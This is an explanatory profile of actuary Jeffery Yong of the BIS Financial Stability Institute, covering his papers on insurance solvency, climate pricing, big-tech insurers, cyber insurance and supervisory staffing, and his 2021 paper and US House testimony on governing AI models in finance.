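# Jeffery Yong: insurance supervision, the BIS Financial Stability Institute and AI in finance

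## From actuary in Malaysia to the Financial Stability Institute

Jeffery Yong is an actuary and a Principal Adviser at the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. Central banks own the BIS, which hosts international work on financial stability. The FSI helps supervisors apply global standards. Supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks or insurers are sound and treat customers properly. Before joining the FSI, Yong worked as an actuary at the Central Bank of Malaysia and then for the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision. His BIS staff page lists 22 publications and gives his main subjects as insurance, technology and climate risk. He wrote some of the technology papers with his colleague Jermy Prenio and others about the regulation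 of AI in banks and insurers, and in 2021 he testified on that subject to a task force of the US House of Representatives.

Work on insurance leads fairly naturally to work on AI, because insurers have long relied on models that use past data to estimate, for example, how many houses will burn or how long pensioners will live. Supervisors therefore had reason to ask who built a model, who checked it and whether anyone could explain its results well before insurers used neural networks. *Managing explanations* (2025), by Yong and three co-authors, examines the difficulties of applying existing guidance on model risk management to AI, according to the summary in the Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review*. Model risk management refers to a firm's controls for building, checking, using and monitoring the models on which it bases decisions. The institute was also giving more attention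 to technology. Its chairman, Fernando Restoy, announced in *The work of the Financial Stability Institute* (2019) that its main series of papers would grow "with a special focus on technology and crisis management". Yong's public biographies give no reason for his own turn to AI, so the connection drawn here is an interpretation based on his work and its setting.

### What a supervisor needs an actuary for

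An insurance policy is a promise that the buyer has little means of checking. The policyholder pays now, but the insurer may owe the money next year or in forty years, when it is too late to discover that the premium was too low. Public supervision is meant to provide the check that buyers can't make themselves. The IAIS's *What we do* describes the aim as "fair, safe and stable insurance markets" for the protection of policyholders. The association's core principles cover licensing, corporate governance, risk management and solvency, as the IAIS's *Standard setting activities* explains. An insurer is solvent if it has enough money to pay what it owes, and actuaries do most of their work on solvency. Madelena Mohamed (2025), in *Keynote speech*, told an audience of actuaries in Kuala Lumpur that risk is "to be understood, to be managed and turned into opportunity".

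An imaginary insurer covers 1,000 houses against fire. Past records suggest that each house has a 1% chance of burning in a given year, and each fire costs 50,000 francs. The insurer should expect ten fires a year and set aside 500,000 francs to pay for them. Ten is only the average, so some years will be worse. If the supervisor wants the insurer to be able to pay in at least 199 years out of 200, and the houses burn independently of one another, the insurer needs enough money for 19 fires, or 950,000 francs. Of this, 500,000 is the estimate of claims and 450,000 is capital. A rule that makes the insurer hold that capital is called a solvency requirement.

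That sum depends almost entirely on the assumption that the houses burn independently. If they stand in one dry valley, fifty of them could burn in a single bad August, at a cost of 2.5 million francs. The insurer's own actuary chooses the assumption, and the insurer may well prefer to hold less capital, so someone at the public authority has to be able to examine and challenge the calculation.

Many authorities have few people who can do this. The IAIS's *Newsletter* (2019) advertised a week of training in Mauritius, with the International Actuarial Association as a partner, to teach insurance supervisors from sub-Saharan Africa the actuarial concepts they need. A second course was to follow in Trinidad and Tobago. In a survey of 23 insurance authorities reported in the IAIS's *Newsletter* (2026), supervisors still described trouble hiring and keeping qualified staff.

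### Training and the years in Malaysia

Yong holds an honours degree in actuarial science from City University, London. He is a Fellow of the Institute of Actuaries in the UK, an Actuary SAA (the title of the Swiss Actuarial Association) and a Chartered Enterprise Risk Actuary, a qualification in managing risk across a whole firm. His IAIS biography also lists a committee seat at the Zurich Actuarial Society and a certificate in data science from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the Southampton Data Science Academy. Of these qualifications, the certificate is the most closely related to his later writing on AI.

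According to the biographies, his career in supervision began at the Central Bank of Malaysia (Bank Negara Malaysia), which supervises insurers as well as setting monetary policy. The SEACEN Centre's *Podcast with BNM DG Pn. Jessica Chew* describes a deputy governor there whose responsibilities include banks, insurance companies, payment systems and money services. Skadden's *Decoding Malaysia's Unique Dual Insurance System and Regulatory Framework* (2026) explains that conventional insurance operates alongside takaful, its Islamic counterpart, each under its own 2013 Act.

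Yong held "several actuarial positions" at the bank, according to his BIS biography, and his IAIS biography says he worked on actuarial and capital issues. Neither gives years or names a rule, and neither links him to Malaysia's risk-based capital framework, though the subject fits his work. The framework ties the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it runs. Malaysia introduced it in 2009, according to The Star's *Further refining risk parameters for insurance* (2016), and Skadden gives January 2027 as the planned start for a new one.

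### Three institutions in Basel

Yong moved from Malaysia to the secretariat of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body established in 1994. Its members are insurance supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions, who together oversee 97% of the world's insurance premiums. Committees of members write the Insurance Core Principles, which apply to the supervision of all insurers, and a further framework for large groups that operate across borders. According to the IAIS, the secretariat supports these committees and runs the association day to day.

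According to his IAIS biography, Yong supported working groups there on solvency, actuarial questions and insurance groups; his BIS biography mentions financial stability and insurance groups. An insurance group is a set of companies under common ownership, often in several countries. Such groups are hard to supervise because each national authority sees only the companies in its own territory, and money can move between them. By the time he reached the FSI, Yong had worked both for an authority that applies insurance rules and on the staff supporting the committees that draft them.

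The three international bodies in this story all have their offices in Basel, and outsiders easily confuse them. The BIS, the oldest, opened in 1930. It lists 63 central banks as its owners, from countries that produce about 95% of world GDP, and serves as their bank and meeting place. It also houses other organisations, including the IAIS, but the BIS's *Overview* states that the IAIS is a separate legal entity and governs itself.

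The FSI, by contrast, is a unit of the BIS. The BIS and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the global standards for banks, set it up in 1998 after a decade of financial crises. Restoy recalls that the FSI began with banking and added training for insurance supervisors in 2002. The institute's *About the FSI* gives its mandate as helping supervisors worldwide implement standards and sound supervisory practice.

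Of the three bodies, only the IAIS sets standards for insurance supervision. The BIS provides office space and other support, and the FSI helps authorities implement what the standard-setters have agreed. An IAIS standard binds insurers only after a national legislature or supervisor turns it into local rules.

No biography gives a date for either move. Yong was already involved in the FSI's work by December 2019, when Actuaries Digital's *Update on supervision of the global insurance sector* (2019) noted that "Jeff Yong" had forwarded an FSI report on climate risk to an international committee of actuaries, though it did not mention his post. The House Financial Services Committee's *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), the printed record of a hearing at which he testified, shows that the chairman introduced him as a principal advisor at the FSI on 13 October 2021. He had therefore joined by then, possibly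 years earlier.

### The work of a Principal Adviser

Although Yong writes papers, his BIS biography puts teaching first. He is "mainly responsible" for the FSI's online courses and for FSI Connect, an e-learning platform whose tutorials he reviews. He also shares responsibility for the programme of outreach events and represents the BIS on an IAIS committee.

FSI Connect has existed since 2004 and is open only to central banks, supervisors and similar public bodies. The Financial Stability Institute counted 10,620 subscriptions from 288 authorities in 155 jurisdictions in 2025. New tutorials that year covered risk-based solvency for insurers, climate scenarios in insurance and what AI may mean for financial stability. The institute has begun to use AI tools to produce its teaching material and plans to add a chatbot to the platform. Five online courses ran in 2025 for nearly 2,000 officials,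 including one on insurance supervision that the institute organised with the IAIS.

The events bring officials together in person or online. There were 34 in 2025, with about 2,900 participants. They included meetings for heads of insurance supervision in Kathmandu, Buenos Aires and Hyderabad. The Financial Stability Institute also scheduled a two-day event in Basel on AI and cyber resilience for September 2026. Yong co-wrote three of the fourteen papers that the institute published in 2025: one on reinsurance and climate, one on AI models that are hard to explain, and one on training supervisors to deal with technology.

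The IAIS biography describes a somewhat different job, in which Yong is responsible for insurance and climate change at the FSI and oversees development of the FSI Connect tutorials. He also represents the BIS in the supervision workstream of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors concerned with climate risk, and co-chairs the network's training initiatives. The BIS page lists neither NGFS role.

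Neither biography is dated, but each can be dated roughly by the committee it names. The IAIS biography lists Yong as a member of the Policy Development Committee. In November 2025 the IAIS announced that it would replace this committee (IAIS, 2025), and the new structure took effect on 1 January 2026 (IAIS, 2026). The BIS biography names one of the new bodies, the Standards and Supervisory Practices Committee, which sets and maintains the association's standards and helps members apply them. The current BIS text therefore dates from 2026, and the IAIS text is older. The IAIS text mentions Yong's papers on AI, so it was probably written after his first paper with Prenio on the subject, in 2021.

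His duties seem to have shifted at some point from climate towards running the courses. He may instead have kept the NGFS roles, with the newer page leaving them out. The FSI continued its climate work. In 2025 it ran an online course on climate and environmental risk with the NGFS and helped to maintain a shared portal of climate training for supervisors.

### How the FSI produces a paper, and what standing it has

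Most of Yong's papers belong to FSI Insights, a series the institute launched in August 2017 to compare how authorities in different countries carry out financial policy. FSI staff write the papers, often with staff of central banks and supervisory agencies, according to an FSI guest article in the IAIS newsletter. The institute also publishes short technical Briefs and a looser series of Occasional Papers, which includes *Managing explanations*.

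The authors compare how a chosen set of authorities handle a practical question, such as how to supervise insurers' use of a new technology. They read the laws and guidance that those authorities have published, then ask officials, by questionnaire or interview, what they do in practice. An insurance paper from December 2018, on cloud computing, drew on public documents and interviews and covered 14 authorities. Another from the same month, on simpler solvency rules for smaller insurers, used a survey of 16. The study of supervisors' staffing that the FSI and the IAIS published jointly in February 2026 combined a survey of 23 authorities with a review of existing assessment reports.

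This is a good way to learn what rules exist and how officials understand them. It is weaker evidence on whether the rules work, because the authorities are describing their own practice and nobody measures the outcome for insurers or policyholders. The samples are also small beside the 200-odd jurisdictions in the IAIS, and "most authorities" means most of those in the sample. Co-authors from national authorities can add detail because they know how a rule operates from the inside, but they may also be slower to criticise it.

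FSI papers are not binding. They are signed by their authors and usually carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) include one in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, a shortened version of an FSI paper. Restoy attached a similar disclaimer to his speech, even though he was chairman. Guidance from the IAIS has a different standing because it comes from the association of supervisors. Before it issued a paper in February 2026 on how insurers should withstand disruptions such as cyber attacks, the IAIS held public consultations in 2024 and 2025 and published the comments.

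The influence of an FSI paper depends on who reads it. The institute counted 303,000 downloads of its publications in 2025, and Yong can also reach the same officials through the courses and his committee seat. When he spoke to the House task force about his first AI paper, he gave the usual disclaimer that he was speaking "entirely in my personal capacity" (Yong, 2021, *Beyond I, Robot*).

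## Papers on insurance: solvency, climate, technology firms and cyber risk

Yong's papers on insurance mostly start from a practical problem that supervisors have to settle. Five FSI Insights papers, published between 2020 and 2026, cover how to measure what an insurer owes, how climate change affects the price of cover, how to treat technology companies that enter insurance, why cyber risk is so hard to insure, and how supervisors can find the staff for all this. Yong co-wrote all five with people from the BIS, the IAIS, the International Monetary Fund, national authorities and elsewhere.

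### Can an accounting standard measure solvency?

An insurer's estimate of what it owes policyholders is one of the largest figures on its balance sheet. If the estimate is too low, the insurer can look solvent when it isn't.

In 2017 the International Accounting Standards Board published IFRS 17, a new standard for measuring insurance liabilities. The previous standard, IFRS 4, let insurers use a variety of methods, some with assumptions fixed years earlier, which made insurers' accounts hard to compare. For *Accounting standards and insurer solvency assessment*, Chong-Tai Bell, Windsor and Yong (2020) surveyed 20 insurance supervisors to learn, among other things, whether they would also use IFRS 17 to judge solvency.

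Under the standard's general model, an insurer estimates a contract's future payments and receipts, weights them by probability, discounts them to present value and adds an adjustment for risk. It then adds the profit it expects but has not yet earned, known as the contractual service margin. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 francs for a three-year policy, expects claims worth 800 and adds 50 in case they turn out worse. The remaining 150 is expected profit, which the insurer may not book on the first day. It records the whole 1,000 as a liability and books the 150 as profit over the three years, as it provides the cover.

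That treatment suits an investor who wants to know how much the insurer earned this year. A supervisor wants to know whether the insurer could still pay claims after a terrible year, and the 150 francs might help with that even though the accounts show them as a liability. Accounting and solvency rules have overlapping purposes, but a supervisor who uses the accounting figure still has to decide how to treat items like this one.

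Few of the surveyed authorities planned to use IFRS 17 for solvency. The main reason was that they did not expect the results to be comparable enough, although the standard is meant to improve comparability. IFRS 17 sets out principles and leaves much to professional judgment, so two careful insurers can value similar obligations differently. Authorities that already had their own working method also thought the costs of switching would outweigh the benefits. Those that did plan to use the standard hoped to benefit from auditors' checks, save insurers money and avoid two sets of accounts that gave conflicting signals.

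Chong-Tai Bell and colleagues were more favourable to IFRS 17 than most of the supervisors they surveyed. They recommended that sceptical supervisors reconsider after some experience with the standard, and that supervisors specify some of the techniques and inputs themselves. They wanted this coordinated globally, because authorities acting alone would soon create many local versions of IFRS 17. Their survey recorded intentions more than two years before the planned start in January 2023, and most jurisdictions had not yet quantified the effect on their insurers. The subject is still being discussed, and the IAIS's *Other supporting material* lists a July 2026 note on what the standard means for authorities that are introducing risk-based solvency rules.

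### When prices follow the climate

Better accounting is of limited use if insurers estimate claims from records that no longer reflect the risk. *Too hot to insure* (Khoo and Yong, 2023) examined how climate change affects pricing and underwriting (deciding whether to grant a policy, and at what price). Yong and Felicia Khoo, who worked at the Global Asia Insurance Partnership, surveyed 11 regulators and nine insurers and brokers.

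In the earlier fire example with 1,000 houses, each owner's share of the expected claims was 500 francs a year. If the chance of a fire doubles to 2% and rebuilding costs 60,000 francs, the share becomes 1,200 francs. The insurer also adds a margin for uncertainty, which grows when nobody knows how quickly the risk will rise. Supervisors generally want insurers to price this way, because an insurer that kept charging 500 francs would eventually be unable to pay claims. But some owners can't afford 1,200 francs, even though they need insurance more as the weather gets worse. At some point the insurer may prefer to leave the area altogether. Khoo and Yong call this the insurability tipping point.

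After the great flood of 2002, German insurers raised premiums in high-risk regions such as Saxony by as much as 60%. They had based premiums on a maximum flood loss of €2.5 billion, drawn from 100 years of observations, but when they looked back over 200 to 300 years, the figure rose to between €11 billion and €15 billion. In the Bahamas, insurers went further and withdrew flood cover from low-lying areas after several hurricanes. Mortgage lending there dried up, property values fell and owners eventually abandoned their homes. These effects on lending and property are why a shortage of insurance also worries bank supervisors.

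Most of the surveyed insurers did not explicitly include climate change in their prices. They assumed that its effects would show up in claims and that they could raise prices when one-year policies came up for renewal. This approach is reasonable if the change is gradual, but it works badly for unprecedented events. If many insurers rely on it, they may all discover the same mistake at once.

The evidence that home insurance was becoming more expensive came mostly from outside the survey. Khoo and Yong cite annual increases of 28–50% in Australia, 21% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom, but note that the figures are not directly comparable and that general inflation explains part of the increases. Their own survey covered nine Singaporean or Asia-Pacific companies, and they did not observe premium increases specifically for climate risk among the insurers surveyed in Asia.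 They explain convincingly how a market could reach a tipping point, but their survey provides little evidence of how close any particular market is to one.

Each remedy has drawbacks. If a government caps premiums, insurers may stop selling. If supervisors demand more capital, policyholders are safer but insurers pass the expense on to them. Public schemes can fill some of the gap. The United Kingdom's Flood Re, for example, takes over flood risk from home insurers at a fixed price linked to the property's council tax band, and raises extra money through a levy on all home insurers. It is due to close in 2039, in the hope that private insurers will then take the risk back. But cheap cover can weaken owners' reasons to protect their houses, and customers may not return to private insurers when the scheme closes.

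Khoo and Yong put more weight on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce damage, such as stronger buildings. If owners in the fire example could bring the chance of a fire back down to 1%, expected claims would fall from 1,200 to 600 francs per house, and the insurer could offer a discount. Khoo and Yong were surprised that some insurers gave no credit for such measures, but they accept that the effect of any one measure on losses is hard to estimate.

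Khoo and Yong are more cautious about supervisors making insurers push their customers to cut emissions. They warn that promoting lower emissions directly could eventually conflict with a supervisor's main task of keeping insurers sound. Authorities in Singapore and the United Kingdom, among others, expect insurers to raise the matter with clients, while Australia's prudential regulator says it does not seek to influence underwriting decisions.

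### Technology companies as insurers, sellers and suppliers

Insurers who can't rely on old claims records look for better data, and large technology companies hold a great deal of it. In *From clicks to claims* (2023), Garcia Ocampo, Taneja, Yong and Julie Zhu of Hong Kong's Insurance Authority studied 18 of these companies in 14 jurisdictions, including Amazon, Apple, Tencent, Grab and Mercado Libre. They relied mainly on public documents and also interviewed regulators.

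The authors sort the companies' activities by role, since the role determines who bears the loss and which rules apply. Take a customer who buys a phone online:

- If the platform owns the insurer that promises to pay for a cracked screen, it is a *risk carrier*. Its insurance company needs a licence and must hold capital like any other.
- If the platform offers another insurer's policy at the checkout, it is an *intermediary*, and rules on fair selling apply.
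- If the insurer runs its claims system on the platform's computers, the platform is a *service provider*. Insurance supervisors then deal with the risk largely through the insurer, which has to manage its dependence on suppliers.

Only five of the 18 companies owned and controlled licensed insurers, mostly in health and non-life insurance, and these insurers were small relative to their parent companies and local markets. Sixteen were registered or licensed to sell insurance. The companies were most active as suppliers of technology, data, healthcare and marketing services. American companies mainly supplied insurers around the world, while Chinese companies acted as insurers, sellers and suppliers in their home market.

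Garcia Ocampo and colleagues attribute the companies' interest to a loop in which more customers produce more data, which improves the services and attracts more customers. Insurance is worthwhile to the companies if it helps sustain this loop, even when it earns little by itself. Existing insurance rules covered these activities, but none were specific to big technology companies. The authors suggest that a new approach might be warranted as the business grows, with international standards covering banking, insurance and payments together.

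The paper's argument is mostly about the future. By its figures, the insurers that these companies own are a minor concern for now, and the dependence of many insurers on the same few suppliers matters more. The argument is also hard for outsiders to check, because the companies publish little about their insurance business, and Alibaba, Baidu and JD had taken their financial arms out of the accounts of their listed groups.

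### Why cyber risk is hard to price

Dependence on shared suppliers is a still larger problem for insurers that cover businesses against computer failures and attacks. Adrien Currat of the BIS, Joe Perry of the IAIS and Yong reviewed this market in *Cyber insurance unpacked* (June 2026). They drew on published research and on interviews with regulators, insurers, brokers and firms that model cyber risk, and they compared the rules in Bermuda, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

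Customers paid $15.3 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, twice as much as in 2020, but growth has since slowed to about 5% a year. Insurance covers about 1% of the economic losses from cyber incidents, a rough figure because estimates of those losses range from around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of large companies buy cover, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones. The authors think weak demand explains more of the shortfall than weak supply: some owners don't know the product exists, and others find it too expensive or don't trust it to pay.

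Cyber insurers have much less data on past losses than fire insurers, who can look up how many houses burned in the past thirty years. Victims of cyber attacks often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they may not notice an intrusion for months. Insurers also share little of their claims data. Even good records quickly become outdated, because attackers change their methods and companies change their software.

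Cyber losses are also linked. A fire insurer can avoid covering too many houses in one dry valley, but a cyber insurer may cover a bakery in Lyon and a shipping company in Osaka that both depend on the same cloud provider, since three companies supply more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one event accumulation risk, and Currat and colleagues consider it the most pressing concern in cyber underwriting. Accidents can cause such events too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. An Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 affected around 70,000 organisations. Estimates of the insured losses from that outage range from $38 million to $581 million, a fifteenfold difference for an event that has already happened, so the price of cover for future events must depend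 heavily on judgment.

Insurers therefore add simulated disasters to their ordinary statistics. Three specialist vendors supply the main models, which can give different results for the same set of policies. The paper takes no position on whether cyber insurance is too cheap or too expensive. Some observers think insurers charge too much out of caution, while others think they charge too little because no truly systemic event has happened yet. Competition also pushes prices up and down, regardless of the models' results.

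Some insurers have covered cyber losses without meaning to. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, policyholders claimed around 85% of the insured losses under property policies that neither included nor excluded cyber attacks, and the insurers had not charged for the risk. The industry calls this "silent cyber". Clearer policy wording has reduced it, but it still accounted for about 7% of insurers' gross losses in each scenario of a British stress test in 2022.

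### AI on both sides of a cyber attack

Currat and colleagues ask whether "silent AI" is now emerging in the same way. Few policies mention AI, so if a self-driving car crashes, for example, it may be unclear whether the motor policy or a cyber policy should pay. The reinsurer Munich Re regards the AI risks in traditional cyber policies as manageable and sees no need for broad exclusions. Currat and colleagues treat AI mainly as worsening the existing problems of unclear wording and linked losses.

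They give most attention to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and judged too dangerous to release to the public. It could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without an expert's help. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had identified a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but produced only two working attacks from them in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same flaws, and it produced 181. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model had been able to complete these tasks before that month. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software first, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

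This could raise or lower an insurer's losses. Cheaper attacks mean more claims, and an attack on one flaw in widely used software could produce thousands of them at once. But if defenders repair flaws first, attackers have fewer to exploit, and a company that tests its own code with AI becomes less risky to insure. The paper leaves open which effect will be larger. It adds that supervisors' existing stress tests may not capture a single AI model finding and exploiting thousands of weaknesses at the same time, and that insurers may have to assess customers continuously instead of once before each policy.

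Financial authorities reacted within weeks, and the paper lists responses from nine jurisdictions. Germany's supervisor was creating a division for short, targeted inspections of computer systems, Hong Kong's monetary authority was forming a task force with the industry, and South Africa's central bank wrote to firms about the duties of boards and senior managers. It was too early to tell whether any of these measures had made firms safer.

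The authors would not force insurers to sell cover for risks they can't assess. They suggest that governments may have to step in for the most extreme losses, perhaps through shared pools like those for terrorism. The British pool, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. The authors think private insurers should still bear part of the loss and that access to public support should depend on strong security.

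### Who will do the supervising?

All of this adds work for authorities that already struggle to hire. *The next generation of insurance supervision* (Lopez Moreira, Simon and Yong, 2026) examined how supervisors obtain and use staff and money. Carlos Lopez Moreira works at the IAIS and Jordan Iilonga Simon at Namibia's financial supervisor. The paper's survey of 23 authorities found trouble with hiring and keeping staff. It used data for the 2023 financial year and covered jurisdictions with about 73% of the world's insurance assets.

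The authorities' other main difficulty was their growing mandates, followed by lack of money. Many can't match private-sector salaries, and some must follow public-sector pay scales even when they need an actuary or a cyber specialist. Most expected to need more staff over the following three years, partly to supervise technology and AI, though one expected to shrink. Lopez Moreira and colleagues argue that as insurers find more uses for AI, supervisors need enough expertise to understand the risks, which may mean paying for training or outside consultants. Technology may also save supervisors some routine work, but they must first buy it and learn to use it.

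Outside actuaries and IT experts were in most demand. Only one authority reported using outside cyber experts, which the authors take as a sign of lesser need. That reading is doubtful, because the same paper lists cyber security among the skills that International Monetary Fund assessments found lacking, and an authority may need a specialist but be unable to afford one. The paper on cyber insurance, published four months later, makes a lesser need look even less likely.

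Yong had written about stretched supervisors before. Badat, Garcia Ocampo and Yong (2021), in *Redefining insurance supervision for the new normal*, considered which remote working practices from the Covid-19 pandemic authorities should keep. They expected remote supervision to stay because it saves effort, but not to replace visits entirely, because officials learn less about how people in a firm behave when they meet them on a screen. The 2020 paper on accounting had reported that many jurisdictions had an acute shortage of people who understood IFRS 17.

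An authority with too few specialists can assign them to the insurers whose failure would do the most harm. Rules can follow the same principle, known as proportionality, by setting lighter or stricter requirements according to a firm's size, complexity or risk. Khoo and Yong found this principle in the climate guidance of Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. An authority may also choose simple rules because it lacks the staff for complicated ones. Hong Kong's Insurance Authority decided not to let insurers calculate their required capital with full models of their own, partly because checking those models would take so much work. Simple rules are easier to enforce but can miss differences in risk between insurers.

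Lopez Moreira and colleagues suggest that authorities compare their resources with international standards and with those of their peers. Such comparisons require care. In their data, supervisors in emerging markets generally had more staff per insurer than those in advanced markets, which could mean closer oversight or inefficiency. The emerging-market supervisors also had a larger share of support staff and fewer technical specialists, so a supervisor with more staff per insurer may still lack the expertise to check a model.

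## 2021: a paper on AI governance and testimony to the US Congress

By 2021 supervisors also had to check models built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data. Banks and insurers were using these models to grant loans, set premiums and look for fraud. In *Humans keeping AI in check*, Prenio and Yong (2021) compared what financial authorities had begun to ask of firms that use such models. Two months after the paper came out, Yong presented its findings to the House task force.

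### How the paper came about

Jermy Prenio, also a Principal Adviser, joined the FSI in 2016. According to his BIS staff page, he writes mainly on technology, including cyber security and "suptech", the tools supervisors use in their own work. He also manages the activities of the Informal Suptech Network. He previously worked at the Institute of International Finance in Washington, where he led the drafting of the global banking industry's views on regulation. As a regulator in the Philippines, he headed the task force on Basel II, a set of capital rules that let some banks measure credit risk with their own models.

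This appears to be Yong's first paper on AI. The only earlier work by either author in its reference list is the 2018 FSI paper on insurers' use of cloud computing, which Prenio co-wrote. Yong told the task force that the two had found regulators' expectations on AI at "a nascent stage". They therefore set out to identify the themes that authorities shared and compare them with what authorities asked of traditional, non-AI models. They also wanted to know whether existing international standards could apply to AI, and what would be difficult in practice.

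They examined 19 policy documents from 16 national or regional authorities, the OECD and the G20. They also interviewed officials at the EU's banking and insurance authorities, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. Most of the documents were discussion papers or high-level principles. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a law on AI in all industries was the most far-reaching.

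Prenio and Yong found that the documents converged on the themes of reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because six of the nine jurisdictions are European, the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and many authorities refer to both. Prenio and Yong also had to use judgment in sorting the material, since authorities use different words for similar ideas.

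### Five themes and one car insurance premium

Suppose a motor insurer trains a model on ten years of claims and uses it to set premiums. A driver named Ana applies for cover, gives her age, postcode and make of car, and lets an app record how she drives. The model sets her premium at 900 francs, while the average customer pays 600.

Supervisors already expected firms to check that a traditional model was reliable by testing its predictions against real outcomes and making sure the data were sound. For AI, authorities put more weight on whether errors would harm particular customers. If the insurer has 10,000 customers, the model might overcharge 500 of them, including Ana, by 300 francs each because few people like them appear in the old data. If it undercharges each of the other 9,500 by about 16 francs, the errors cancel out. The insurer collects the right total and stays solvent, so a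 check on its total income would not reveal the errors.

Machine learning also complicates model approval. Firms typically need a supervisor's approval for significant changes to their internal models, but some AI models adjust themselves whenever new data arrive. Prenio and Yong thought it made no sense to require approval for every adjustment unless the model's performance or results changed significantly.

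A firm's board and senior management were already accountable for its models, as for everything else it did. Existing rules also covered staff who overrule a model, partly because their decisions might be worse than the model's. Under the Basel rules, a bank must record such overrides of its credit ratings and track their performance separately. In the AI documents, authorities presented human intervention more as a necessary protection against unfair results. They wrote of a human "in the loop", who intervenes in the model's decisions, and a human "on the loop", who intervenes in its design and reviews it later. An underwriter who checks Ana's quote before it goes out is in the loop, while a manager who reviews last month's quotes is on it.

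Authorities also wanted firms to answer to their customers, which Prenio and Yong call external accountability. Ana should be able to ask about her quote, appeal against it and supply new facts, for example that a crash on her record was her brother's. There was a precedent in the United States, where consumers could already demand their credit reports and have mistakes corrected.

Supervisors already expected two kinds of transparency from firms, which were the ability to explain a model's output to a human and records good enough for an auditor to retrace how the firm built and used the model. Disclosure to customers was new. The insurer would have to tell Ana that a model set her premium, which data it used and how the data affected the price. Singapore's authority pointed out that customers who are given too much detail may learn to manipulate the model. Prenio and Yong suggest a rough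 test of whether a supervisor will be able to follow a model: if board members without technical training can understand the general idea, supervisors most likely can too.

Fairness was the largest departure. Laws often require insurers to treat customers fairly, but supervisors did not usually test traditional models explicitly for fairness. The AI documents included such a test, and mostly described fairness as avoiding discrimination without defining it further. If the app shows that Ana brakes late and speeds, few people would object to a higher premium, but charging her more because of her postcode is harder to justify. Meredith Broussard of New York University, who testified alongside Yong, said that American neighbourhoods are segregated enough for a postcode to act as a proxy for race. The EU's insurance authority wanted every pricing factor to be causally linked to risk as well as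 correlated with it, and a postcode might only be correlated.

Prenio and Yong call the concept "somewhat nebulous" and note that researchers have more than 20 mathematical definitions of it. The definitions can conflict. If one group of drivers costs an insurer 500 francs a head and another of equal size costs 700, the insurer can charge everyone 600 or charge each group its own cost, but not both. Some authorities left the choice of definition to each firm. Prenio and Yong thought this appropriate but warned that some firms would find it hard and that the result might fall short of what consumers expect.

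Ethics is broader still and covers any exploitation of customers or harm to them. International standards already required boards to set codes of conduct, but supervisors did not typically apply these explicitly to models. An accurate and unbiased premium for Ana would still be unethical if the insurer had trained its model on illegally obtained location data. The Dutch central bank went further and wanted firms to have an ethical code to help them decide whether to use AI for a task at all.

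### What Prenio and Yong concluded

They found that existing standards already covered most of these issues. The Insurance Core Principles and their banking equivalent require models to be checked and documented, and make boards responsible for them. Fairness was the main gap, and it was wider in banking, where global standards focus on banks' soundness and do not directly address how customers are treated. Consumer law covered fairness in the European Union, South Africa and the United States, among others, but in some jurisdictions it did not explicitly mention discrimination.

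Prenio and Yong suggested writing non-discrimination into such laws. This would give financial authorities a legal basis for guidance on AI and let them hold decisions by AI, traditional models and people to the same standard. Yong told the task force that there might be room to do more on ethics as well as fairness.

They also wanted requirements to vary with risk, in line with the principle of proportionality. Their proposed scheme divides models by whether they deal with customers and by how much damage they could do:

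- A customer support chatbot would face general rules on governance, plus requirements on fairness, ethics and data privacy.
- A model that assesses creditworthiness would face stricter versions of all these and closer scrutiny from conduct supervisors, who look at how firms treat customers. Ana's premium would presumably belong here.
- A model that calculates a firm's required capital would need approval and closer scrutiny from prudential supervisors, who look at whether firms are sound.
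- A model for internal administration would need only the general rules.

The scheme helps an authority decide where to send its few specialists. It offers much less detail on what an insurer would have to do to satisfy those specialists, which is what firms were asking for. The authorities in the survey saw little need for more high-level principles, and most were working on practical guidance with the industry.

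One model can concern several authorities at once. If Ana's insurer became known for discriminating, it might lose enough customers to weaken its solvency, turning a conduct problem into a prudential one. In the paper, Prenio and Yong called for conduct and prudential supervisors to coordinate, and in his testimony Yong added data protection authorities. Prenio and Yong also saw room for international standards on AI in finance, a question they returned to with Crisanto and Leuterio in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024).

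### The hearing of 13 October 2021

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence of the House Financial Services Committee met by video link. Yong appeared voluntarily. The other witnesses were Broussard, Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI, Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, and Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry association. Each had five minutes. Yong went through the five themes and made the case for a tailored approach. He told members that AI models are complex and hard to explain, which makes it difficult for supervisors to judge whether firms meet the other principles.

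Yong answered one question during the session, from Barry Loudermilk, a Republican from Georgia. Loudermilk had argued that a lending model is supposed to separate people who can repay from people who can't, and that developers should keep thorough records so that regulators can trace any unwanted bias. He asked whether records would help with accountability and transparency. Yong replied that they would, because "without record-keeping, there is no transparency", and without transparency nobody can easily judge whether a model is reliable or biased. A few minutes later, King cautioned that the code behind some systems changes so often that records quickly become complicated. Even with perfect records, a regulator could see what went into Ana's premium but not necessarily why it came out at 900 francs. The printed record also lists Yong's written answers to questions from Sylvia Garcia, a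 Democrat from Texas.

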